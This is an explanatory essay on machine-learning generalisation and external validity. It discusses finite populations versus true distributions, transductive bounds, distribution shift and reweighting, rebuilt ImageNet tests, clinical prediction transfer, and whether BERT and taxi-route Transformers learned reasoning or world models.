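Suppose a bank wants to predict defaults and records many attributes of each borrower. One profile combines a very high income with other favourable attributes. Only three people in the whole population fit it, and two of them happen to default. The true default rate for this profile is 2/3, and a bank that knew every such rate exactly would refuse these people loans. But if the period covered were slightly longer and included a fourth such person, the rate would be 1/2 or 3/4.

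The population also has to include both past and future borrowers, or the bank could not use it to learn about new applicants. Suppose the two defaults are already in the bank's records and the third person, who will repay, applies next month. The default rate of 2/3 is exactly right for the population, but it leads the bank to refuse the only future applicant. Sampling from a fixed distribution can draw the same person again, whereas real borrowers' past decisions do not recur as new cases.

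A defender of true distributions could reply that the two defaults were bad luck and that the true probability for such people is low, perhaps 2%. That is probably a better forecast, but the bank can get it only by assuming that the rare profile behaves like similar, more common ones, and the answer depends on which profiles it considers similar. Höltgen and Williamson make the same point about the risk of lung cancer. The rate among people "like you" changes with the attributes used to define the group, such as age, country, smoking and diet, and with enough attributes you are the only person left in it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, another paper from 2026, concludes that a probability of finding a job isn't a property of a person, because it depends on the chosen description and model, and on data about other people.

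Whether the idealised population exists affects how institutions can justify their decisions. The Austrian public employment service developed a model to help allocate job training. When critics objected to it, the service replied that the model's predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". If no such real chances exist, a low average error can still show that the model is useful, but the service has to defend its choice of data and attributes separately.

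### One year of census data or four

Höltgen and Williamson used ACS Income, a US Census Bureau data set used to study income prediction, to test how much the choice of population matters. For each of the four largest states, they trained pairs of models, one on 2017 data and the other on the same data plus data from 2014 to 2016. Both models in each pair then made predictions for people in the 2018 data.

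For the best models, which combine many small decision trees, about 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10% between the two versions, but accuracy hardly changed. Even more predictions changed in smaller states and with more finely tuned models of similar accuracy. Accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either period, although the choice can matter a great deal to an individual.

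The choice of years may not have caused all of this disagreement. Two models trained on different random samples from a single year would also differ somewhat, and the four-year models had more data. Höltgen and Williamson cite research on credit, rearrest and medical data in which models with nearly the lowest possible loss often gave the same person predictions 20 to 40 percentage points apart, even when the models were of the same type and used the same attributes.

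Someone who believes in a true distribution can attribute such disagreements to estimation error that would shrink with more data. Höltgen and Williamson reply that more data about people has to come from other years or places, which changes the population. Their models trained on 2014 data became less accurate with each later year. The experiment shows that "the population" is too vague a description for anyone who cares about individual predictions, but it can't settle whether a true distribution exists.

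### Counting draws from a finite population

Learning theory seems to need a distribution to explain why training error says anything about new cases. Höltgen and Williamson show that counting can do much of the same work. Imagine 20 students and a fixed predictor that is wrong about four of them. We put ten students in the training set and leave ten out, which we can do in 184,756 ways:

| Mistakes in the training set | Mistakes among the rest | Number of draws |
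|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 77,220 |
| 1 or 3 | 3 or 1 | 91,520 |
| 0 or 4 | 4 or 0 | 16,016 |

In 91% of the draws, the two error rates differ by at most 20 percentage points. With 2,000 students, 400 mistakes and a training set of 1,000, the rates differ by more than 10 points in fewer than one draw in ten million. These are facts about a list of students, so they would hold even if nothing in the world were random.

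The theorem extends this to every predictor in a class at once, so it also covers one that a program chose for its low training error. The size of the class enters through its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that its predictors can label in every possible way. For thresholds on a grade, $d=1$: a threshold can pass or fail any one student, but it can't fail the better of two students and pass the other. Take $n$ training cases and at least as many remaining ones, with $n>2/\varepsilon$. The share of draws in which any predictor's error on the remaining cases differs from its training error by more than $\varepsilon$ is less than

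$$9\,\frac{(2n)^d}{d!}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/4}.$$

For thresholds with $n=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 2.5 in a million. In all other draws, a threshold that fits the training set perfectly is wrong about at most 10% of the remaining students.

Höltgen and Williamson slightly adapted a classical theorem by Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of learning theory, and their bound becomes his as the number of remaining cases grows without limit. Like his, it shows that training error is informative when the class is small enough and the sample large enough, but it gives no useful guarantee for the memoriser or any other class that can fit arbitrary labels. The main change is that the guarantee is about the error rate on actual cases that somebody could in principle check.

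Researchers had studied fixed populations before in transductive learning, where a program gets the test inputs without their labels. According to *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025), Vapnik was the first to state this approach explicitly, and theorists lose little by working with a simple version of it. In *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications*, Yang (2026) proved an error bound for classes that contain a perfect predictor. The bound shrinks at the same rate as the standard i.i.d. bound, but in transductive learning the only randomness is in which of the fixed cases go into the training set.

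Sampling with or without replacement makes very little difference when the sample is small and the population is large. Müller and colleagues use the fact that, when drawing $n$ cases from $N$, the choice changes the probability of any result by at most $n^2/(2N)$. For 1,000 people from a country of 340 million, this limit is about 0.15 percentage points.

The theorem counts the possible draws but doesn't identify the one we got. If a lottery chose the training set, each draw was equally likely and a bad one was improbable. Survey statisticians rely on this kind of randomisation, and *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) uses it to get unbiased estimates for the unsampled part of a population whether or not the model is true. But suppose ten of the 20 students took the exam last year and the other ten will take it next year. If all four mistakes concern next year's students,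 the predictor has a training error of zero and a future error of 40%. Only 8,008 of the possible draws, about 4%, are like this, but we can't conclude that this outcome was improbable, because the students were divided by exam year and not by lottery.

### A real population that the data can't reach

Höltgen and Williamson object that nobody can say which distribution is the true one. Nickel (2024), in *No free delivery service*, studies a population that is easy to define and argues that the usual data still can't support a test. The population is every pairing of a user with an item, such as a book or a film, and the aim is to predict what each user would think of each item. The data are passive, meaning that nobody chose which pairings to observe. People rate what they happened to pick or what a website recommended, so a few users and items have many ratings and most have few.

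Nickel assumes that the full table of ratings has rank at most $k$, which means that every user's ratings are a weighted mix of the same $k$ basic patterns. Even if we knew the patterns, we would need at least $k$ ratings from a user to work out the $k$ weights. With fewer, infinitely many sets of weights match the ratings we have, and they can imply completely different ratings for the items the user hasn't rated. Likewise, we need at least $k$ ratings of each item.

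The formal result also assumes that every pairing counts equally in the target population and that all tables of low enough rank that match the data are equally likely. Under these assumptions, if any user or item has fewer than $k$ ratings, an estimate from the test data has zero probability of coming within any fixed distance of the true error. This includes estimates that reweight the data to correct for how it was collected.

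We can still hope for a valid test on the users and items with enough ratings, but their number falls quickly as $k$ grows. With figures that match a well-known set of book ratings, Book Crossing, Nickel calculates the share of users with enough ratings:

| Assumed rank of the table | Users with enough ratings |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 58.8% |
| 20 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

Collecting more data in the same way helps very slowly, because most new ratings go to users and items that already have many. Nickel calculates that in a hypothetical system with ten million items, it would take at least $2\times10^{21}$ observations, on average, to see a randomly chosen item once.

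In an experiment on MovieLens 100k, a standard set of film ratings, Nickel built 100 tables of rank 50 that all matched the known ratings almost exactly. On the missing ratings, the median difference between two tables was 23% to 49% of the full range, depending on the pair. The problem also affects some groups more than others. At rank 60, 67% of technicians met the condition for a valid test, compared with 14% of homemakers.

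The probability of zero depends heavily on the assumption that all matching tables are equally likely. When missing ratings can be any real number and all are equally likely, nearly all of them are enormous. (Strictly, no probability distribution is uniform over all real numbers, and Nickel treats bounded ratings separately.) Real tastes are surely more regular than that. Nickel answers that any further assumption about tastes would itself need testing, and that testing it on the same ratings would be circular. This seems a sound argument against claiming that the data alone validate a predictor, but it doesn't show that such predictors are bad.

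The argument also depends on weighting all pairings equally. A bookshop may care only about books its customers are likely to come across, and Nickel agrees that passive data can support conclusions about the kinds of cases the system already produces. Nickel does not object to test sets in general. If someone draws the test cases independently from the target population, Hoeffding's inequality applies to any fixed predictor, with no assumption about tastes. Nickel extends the argument to factual questions put to language models, where it also depends on which questions we want to count.

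### Why keep the idealisation?

One reason is that independent draws make the mathematics much easier. The finite-class bound, for example, relies on multiplying the probabilities of fitting each example. In a fixed population, every hard case that goes into the training set is missing from the test set, so the two error rates depend on each other. Yang needed special methods to handle this dependence, and an earlier bound of the same kind held only if one set was much larger than the square of the other.

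We can also use a distribution without believing that it exists. Hennig (2020), in *Frequentism-as-model*, proposes that statisticians temporarily treat data as if a random process had generated them, while remembering that this is a model. Calling two borrowers "identically distributed" then means we have decided to ignore their differences for a particular purpose. Others can criticise that decision using what they know about borrowers, even when there are too few data to show a problem.

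Hennig gives an example to show why such decisions are unavoidable. Under a model of fair, independent coin flips, a series of 50 zeros, 50 ones, 50 zeros and 50 ones is exactly as probable as any irregular series of the same length. Most people would still reject the model, because they have decided that long runs matter.

Hennig agrees with Höltgen and Williamson that the distribution isn't literally true, and complains that researchers often interpret their results as if it were. Höltgen and Williamson disagree with Hennig mainly about whether a careful user can avoid that mistake. They have good reason to want the population named instead when decisions are about people, because someone can shut down an argument by claiming to know a person's "real" risk.

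Even after naming the population, we can't say how good our predictions will be without assumptions about the future, as Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge. Wolpert argued much the same for every fitted function. But we can postpone the assumption. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) first derives bounds without using probability, from how much a predictor changes when its data change, and introduces a distribution only at the end.

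The assumption is riskier in less stable settings. Höltgen and Williamson limit their argument mainly to data about people. They think many languages may be stable enough that assuming a distribution does little harm, though dialects can cause similar problems. Some settings are stable only until somebody acts on the predictions. Seldin gives the example of a program that learns from past data to predict congestion on a network link. If engineers use its forecasts to reroute traffic, the forecasts become wrong.

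## When do results carry over to another population?

A fitted predictor may fail in another population even though the method that trained it works well there. So before asking whether a result will carry over, we have to say whether it is about the predictor or the method.

### Models, methods, patterns and rankings

Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, a checklist for scientific research that uses machine learning, distinguish three kinds of claim that can have external validity, and give an example of each:

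- **A pattern in the world.** Mathur and colleagues found that the median sender of US campaign emails in the 2020 election cycle used sensationalist clickbait in 37% of them. Is the figure similar in other elections?
- **A fitted model.** Dugas and colleagues built a model to forecast flu cases in a city, so that medical centres could prepare for outbreaks. Does the same model forecast other years as well?
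- **A learning algorithm.** Bansak and colleagues developed a way to assign refugees to places where they are likely to find work, and estimated from past data that it would raise employment by roughly 40 to 70%. Does the approach also work in other periods? They didn't propose that governments use the particular model they had fitted, so their claim could hold even if that model were useless elsewhere.

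A claim can also compare methods. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?*, give the example of ResNet, a network design that beat an older one, VGG, on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. The claim that progress on ImageNet generally brings progress on CIFAR-10 is broader, because it concerns the ranking of all methods.

Often people want to go further and draw conclusions about a whole task, such as classifying images. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide the route from a test score to such a conclusion into steps, each with conditions that would be enough to justify it:

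| Step | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on the population behind the test | The test data are independent of the model, i.i.d. and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would score about the same on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and populations, and the chosen metric is informative about other metrics |
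| Conceptualisation | It would do about as well at the task in general | The benchmark captures the task, the data represent its categories and the metric reflects success |

Hoeffding's inequality supports only the generalisation step. Extrapolation mostly requires evidence from other data sets, and conceptualisation requires an argument about what the task is. That argument has some weak points for ImageNet. About 20% of the images have several plausible labels but only one official label. To compensate, the ImageNet competition accepted an answer if any of a model's five guesses was right. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model could label a dog "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" and be marked correct.

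### How populations differ

We can write a population as $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, where $P(x)$ describes the inputs and $P(y\mid x)$ the relation between input and label. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation stays the same, as when a clinic starts to see older patients. In label shift, the label frequencies change but cases with a given label look the same as before, as when an illness becomes more common without changing its symptoms. In concept drift, the relation itself changes, as with the scans that were more likely to come from cancer patients in one group of hospitals than in another.

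Covariate shift can change a score a lot even if nothing about the predictor changes. Suppose a predictor is right for 98% of younger patients and 60% of older ones. A test on 950 younger and 50 older patients gives 931 + 30 = 961 right answers, or 96.1%. At a clinic where half the patients are older, the accuracy is

$$0.5\times 98\% + 0.5\times 60\% = 79\%.$$

We can get this figure from the original test by reweighting. Each patient's weight is their group's share of the new population divided by its share of the old one, which is 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.526 for younger patients and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for older ones. The 931 right answers for younger patients then count as 490 and the 30 for older patients count as 300, for a total of 790 out of 1,000.

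The reweighted estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on only 50 older patients. Its 95% margin of error is about ±7 percentage points, compared with about ±1 for the original score.

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, prove that reweighting works in general under two conditions. The relation between input and outcome must be the same in both populations, and every kind of input in the new population must be possible in the old one. The predictor doesn't have to be correct, and the method needs only inputs from the new population, not outcomes. They call any variable associated with the size of the errors, such as age in our example, a prediction error modifier. If its distribution differs between the populations, the old score is wrong for the new population.

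When the conditions fail, reweighting can give a wrong estimate with no sign that it is wrong, or no estimate at all. Suppose the correct yes-or-no answer is reversed for every older patient at the new clinic. The predictor is now right for 40% of them, so its accuracy there is 69%, but the reweighted estimate is still 79% because the weights depend only on age. Or suppose the original test included no older patients. Then their weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, and we could conclude from the data only that the accuracy at the new clinic is between 49% and 99%.

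Label shift needs different weights. The predictor might now be 98% accurate on healthy people and 60% accurate on ill people. If the share of ill people rises from 5% to 50%, its overall accuracy again falls from 96.1% to 79%, but the share of positive results that are correct rises from 61% to 97%. Weights based on symptoms would be wrong here, because people with the same symptoms are now more likely to be ill. We would have to weight by the label, which requires knowing how common the illness is in the new population.

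### ImageNet, rebuilt

These calculations assume that we know how the populations differ. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to avoid any difference by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in the same way as the old ones. They drew new images from the original sources, which for ImageNet meant the photo-sharing site Flickr and pictures uploaded in a similar period, and they followed the original labelling instructions. Paid online workers selected the ImageNet pictures, as before, while two of the researchers took the place of CIFAR-10's student labellers. Then they tested existing models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images:

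| Model | Accuracy on the old test | Accuracy on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10: an early network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet: AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet: a method older than deep networks | 35.1% | 24.1% |

Every model did worse on the new images. When allowed five guesses per image, the best ImageNet network lost about as much accuracy as the field had gained in five years.

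Chance can't explain the drops in accuracy, because the margins of error were about one percentage point. Later models tended to lose less than earlier ones. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. This is evidence against the explanation that researchers had tuned their models to the old test sets, which they had used for almost a decade, because the later models would have had the most tuning and should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues can't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, but they think the main cause is that the new images come from a slightly different population.

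Another of their experiments shows how slight a difference can matter. They recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the category in question, and built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures:

| Average selection frequency | Average change from the original accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| 0.93 | +2.1 points |

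All three sets have correct labels, and each reasonably fits the description "photos like those in ImageNet". The choice among them changes accuracy by 14 points, roughly the difference between the best and worst post-AlexNet networks in the experiment.

The table doesn't fully explain the drop on the main test set, whose average frequency of 0.73 was slightly higher than the original images' 0.71. By this measure, the new images should have been no harder. But with as few as ten workers judging a picture, the frequency is only a rough measure of how clear the picture is, and two sets with the same average could still differ in difficulty.

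### Predicting new accuracy from old

The new scores were lower but easy to predict from the old ones. On a plot of new accuracy against old, the models lie close to a straight line. A line fits even better on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $\alpha$ by $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $\alpha$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, the best ImageNet network fell from 0.95 to 0.59, AlexNet from 0.16 to −0.15 and the older method from −0.38 to −0.70. The drops of 0.36, 0.31 and 0.32 are almost the same, although the three models are very different.

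Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that would produce such a line. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})=\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}.$$

Harder images mean a larger $\mu$. If the spread stays the same, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and it assumes that the same images are difficult for all classifiers.

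Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines in many other settings, with more than 3,000 trained models. They measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for, on the probit scale. Some of their results:

| Old and new population | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a rebuilt version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
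| ImageNet and a rebuilt version | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images and those of later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos and those from other cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, older methods such as nearest neighbour fell on the same line as modern networks. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the old population, only moved it along that line.

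In other settings, accuracy on the old population was not linearly related to accuracy on the new one. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among the models with 95% accuracy on the old population, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained the tissue and took the images.

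The line also mostly disappeared when Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, with an $R^2$ of only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This fits a theorem they proved for simple artificial data. It guarantees a nearly straight line for linear classifiers if the spread of the data changes only by an overall factor and the centres of the two classes move in a random direction unrelated to the classifiers. The guarantee no longer holds if someone who knows the classifiers picks the direction.

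The relation can even reverse. Suppose staff at one hospital put a tag on each scan that matches the diagnosis 95% of the time, while at a new hospital the tag matches only half the time. Diagnosis from the tissue is 85% accurate at both. A model that uses the tag for a randomly chosen share $s$ of scans and the tissue for the rest has an accuracy of $85+10s$ percent in the old hospital and $85-35s$ percent in the new one. Among such models, accuracy in the new hospital falls by 3.5 points for each point gained in the old one.

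Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data together with nuisance features, which carry no information about the label, can be enough to make accuracy on the original population correlate negatively with accuracy on the new one. A model that fits wrongly labelled training examples may use these features to single them out, and can then make errors when the features change. They also prove conditions under which a linear classifier's error on the new population must be large.

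So whether there is a straight line depends on the two populations and the particular collection of models. To check whether it holds for a new hospital, someone needs labelled cases from that hospital, and they could use those cases to test their own model directly.

### Do rankings carry over when scores don't?

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to a model's error rate on other image problems, but that ImageNet rankings are a reasonable guide to which models are better. They cite Kornblith and colleagues, who compared 16 ImageNet models and found that they ranked almost the same on other image sets. They also cite Salaudeen and Hardt, who trained six well-known designs from scratch on a different image collection, ImageNot, and found that the gains from one design to the next were similar to those on ImageNet. For language, Miller (2022, *Validity Challenges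 in Machine Learning Benchmarks*) rebuilt the test for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and added tests based on three other kinds of text. All models scored substantially lower on the other kinds of text, but their ranking often stayed the same.

This is good evidence that progress on these benchmarks was real. It is weaker evidence about the choice between two good models, because most of the agreement comes from comparing models whose scores are far apart. The best network on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the fourth-best came first. Among the tumour detectors with equal scores on the old population, some were useless at the new hospital. Liao and colleagues also mention that training on ImageNet first helped models to classify chest X-rays, but the models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better on the X-rays.

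A change in the mix of patients is enough to reverse a ranking. Compare the predictor that is right for 98% of younger and 60% of older patients with one that is right for 95% and 80%:

| Share of older patients | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.1% | 94.3% |
| 13% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 87.5% |

Both predictors are unchanged, and so is their accuracy in each age group. A ranking is safe from this kind of reversal only if the higher-ranked predictor is at least as accurate as the other in every group. That may be common when one model is more capable than another, which would help explain why rankings have held up so well on photographs.

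Rankings don't help with perfect predictors, which all tie for first place. The line doesn't help either. An accuracy of 100% is infinite on the probit scale, so any upward-sloping line predicts a perfect score on the new population too. That prediction can be badly wrong, as it was for the pass-fail predictor in the course with extra credit.

Even a correct ranking doesn't tell a hospital whether the best model is good enough to use. That depends on the score.

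### Predicting who will respond to a drug

Antipsychotic drugs help some people with schizophrenia more than others, and doctors would like to know in advance whom they will help. Chekroud (2018), in *T107. WHY VALIDATION MATTERS*, described an attempt to predict this using data from 1,511 patients in five randomised trials. The models predicted whether a patient's symptom score would fall by 25% in four weeks, using 125 variables recorded before treatment, including symptom scales and blood tests.

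Chekroud and colleagues published a fuller analysis in 2024, *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*. Their models were highly accurate within the trial they were developed on but no better than chance on patients from other trials. Combining data from several trials to predict outcomes in another trial didn't help.

Chekroud's models may have failed in other trials both because the trials differed and because the models had too many predictors. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, a paper from 2025, reports predictions that generalised after training on only 384 patients, with 33 informative predictors. When the researchers added many uninformative predictors, even 1,414 patients weren't enough for the predictions to generalise. Each extra predictor gives the training method another way to fit accidents of the sample. To the extent that this happened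 to Chekroud's models, they would also have done badly on new patients from their own trial, and the problem was one of internal validity.

Other models have transferred with modest success. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) trained models on two groups, 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 people with a first episode of psychosis, and tested each model on the other group. It scored predictions of remission by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for patients who reach remission and the accuracy for those who don't, so guessing scores 50%. The models scored 62.4% to 69% within their own group and 63.5% to 65.7% in the other.

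The failure in the five trials is a strong reason not to trust a model just because it is accurate within one trial. But this result also has limited external validity, so it doesn't show that every model of this kind will fail elsewhere.

### Familiar and unfamiliar patients

When a model does worse at a new hospital, we can't tell from a single score whether the model is bad or the patients are different. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) propose splitting the new hospital's patients into those who resemble the patients used to develop the model and those who don't, and scoring the model on each group.

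They measure resemblance with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a patient's record into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. It learns from the original hospitals' patients, so it reconstructs similar records well and unusual ones badly. A patient counts as unfamiliar if their reconstruction error is larger than that of 90% of the original patients. The original hospitals can share the autoencoder without sharing their patients' records.

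Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried this on 10,693 patients who had received a new heart valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. About 3.3% of them died within 30 days. The researchers trained a model to predict these deaths using data from four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital had been the test hospital once. They measured the model's error with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Lower scores are better.

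How to read the results depends on where people will use the model. If the four original hospitals will keep using it and a fifth hospital serves only as a check, it makes sense to reweight the fifth hospital's patients to resemble the original ones. In the ordinary external test, the model did worse at Hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5 than on held-out patients from the original hospitals. After reweighting, the gap shrank or vanished at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which suggests that the gap there came mostly from the mix of patients.

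The gap remained at Hospital 5. Reweighting raised its death rate from 2.7% to 2.8%, still below the 3.4% at the other hospitals, so Azizmalayeri and colleagues suspect that patients there have different chances of survival from similar patients elsewhere. Weights based on inputs couldn't correct such a difference. But 2.7% of 1,672 patients is only about 45 deaths, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.8 percentage points, so the difference in death rates could also be due to chance.

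If the fifth hospital wants to use the model itself, its unfamiliar patients are part of the target population, and reweighting them away would hide the model's worse performance on them. The model had a worse Brier score for unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals. These patients were a small group at Hospitals 2 and 3, where Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest using the model with a warning system that withholds predictions for them. Hospitals 1, 4 and 5 had many more, so the researchers recommend adapting the model there.

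Some of the difference in Brier scores may arise simply because the unfamiliar patients are sicker. If everyone in a group has a 3% risk of dying and the model correctly predicts 3%, its expected Brier score is 0.03 × 0.97 ≈ 0.03. In a group with a 10% risk, an equally correct model has a worse expected score, 0.09. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also found differences between the groups in how well the model ranked patients who died above patients who survived, so the difference in risk is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

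The split is most useful for covariate shift, because the autoencoder examines only the inputs. If similar patients have different chances of survival at Hospital 5, their inputs will still resemble the training data, and the warning system will let their predictions through. The hospital can detect this only by comparing the predictions with its own patients' outcomes.

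## How does the choice of test change what we say a model learned?

When a model does worse at a new hospital, the relation between symptoms and outcomes may have changed, in which case even a perfect rule for the old hospital would fail. Some researchers rule this out by choosing tasks based on a known rule or structure that never changes, such as the laws of logic, the streets of a city or the law of gravity. A model that followed it exactly would pass any fair test of it. In the experiments below, models did almost perfectly on one test and badly on another, and researchers still disagree about what some of these models had learned.

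### Logic problems from two generators

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to teach logical deduction to BERT, an early Transformer language model. Each problem lists facts and rules in simple English and ends with a query. Suppose Alice is kind, anyone kind is happy, and anyone both happy and rich is calm. The query "Alice is calm" counts as false because nothing proves that Alice is rich. The problems have up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and take up to six steps of deduction.

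BERT can represent the correct procedure for deduction. Zhang and colleagues set one network's weights by hand so that each layer after the first carries out one step, and the network solved every problem of up to ten steps. They wanted to know whether training would find such weights.

They wrote two programs to generate problems. Rule-Priority picks facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. Label-Priority decides at random which statements should be true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every possible problem, but with different probabilities. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each program, set some aside for testing and trained BERT on the rest:

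| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
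| Both | Label-Priority, slightly modified | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Someone who tested each model only on the type of problem it was trained on would probably conclude that it had learned to reason, as earlier researchers had concluded from similar results. Training a model on both types seemed to work until Zhang and colleagues changed one of the problem generators so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

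One reason for the failures is that the number of rules is correlated with the answer. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the answer is more often "true" for problems with many rules. Under Rule-Priority, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. To test whether BERT was using this shortcut, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced set in which the number of rules, up to 80, did not predict the answer. On six-step problems, the model trained on ordinary Rule-Priority data scored 88.3% on the balanced set, down from 95.5%. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on Label-Priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on ordinary data.

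The remaining errors suggest that BERT was using other shortcuts too. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also correlate with the answer, and combinations of features can predict it more accurately. The answer is true for 90.8% of problems with 15 facts, and for 99.1% of those that also have exactly 58 rules of a certain average length. Balancing just that combination would require generating about 56 times as many problems, so removing every such correlation isn't feasible.

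Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. This follows if "reason" means carrying out the correct procedure, which would work equally well on problems from either generator. But the model trained on Rule-Priority data correctly answered more than 99% of problems with up to two steps from each generator. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against BERT having learned a complete procedure than against it having learned a partial one that fails on long deductions.

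Both generators give every problem a positive probability, so a model with zero error under one has zero error under the other. An accuracy of 95.5% under one generator does not guarantee similar accuracy under the other, because the six-step problems that the model got wrong made up 4.5% of the first distribution and 42.7% of the second.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on directions for taxi rides. Each ride consists of a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or southwest, and the model predicts the next turn. It never receives the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks through the same streets.

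The models scored very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the next turns they ranked most likely were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain why legal moves are weak evidence of what a model has learned. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A column is illegal only when it is full, so two very different positions can have the same legal moves for hundreds of turns. A test can distinguish them only if it checks long enough sequences of moves.

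They therefore added two tests. To test compression, they took two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. To test distinction, they took routes that led to different situations and checked whether the model allowed the continuations that are legal in only one of them. They also sometimes replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, forcing a detour that a driver with a map could handle by planning a new route.

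| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

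Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional mistakes alone could explain this, they added random mistakes to true routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering Manhattan's street map.

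Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this for the random-walk model. They measured the average internal activity associated with each intersection. On new rides, they could identify the taxi's location from the activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. At intersections they hadn't used to fit the readout, they could also identify which intersection a legal turn would lead to with 89.2% accuracy.

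A readout can find information that the model never uses, so Beckmann and colleagues also edited the model's activity, replacing the pattern for the taxi's true location with the pattern for another intersection one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test this way, the model then chose the correct turn for the new location in more than half of the trials. They conclude that the model has an accurate map and uses it, but sometimes fails to track the taxi's location.

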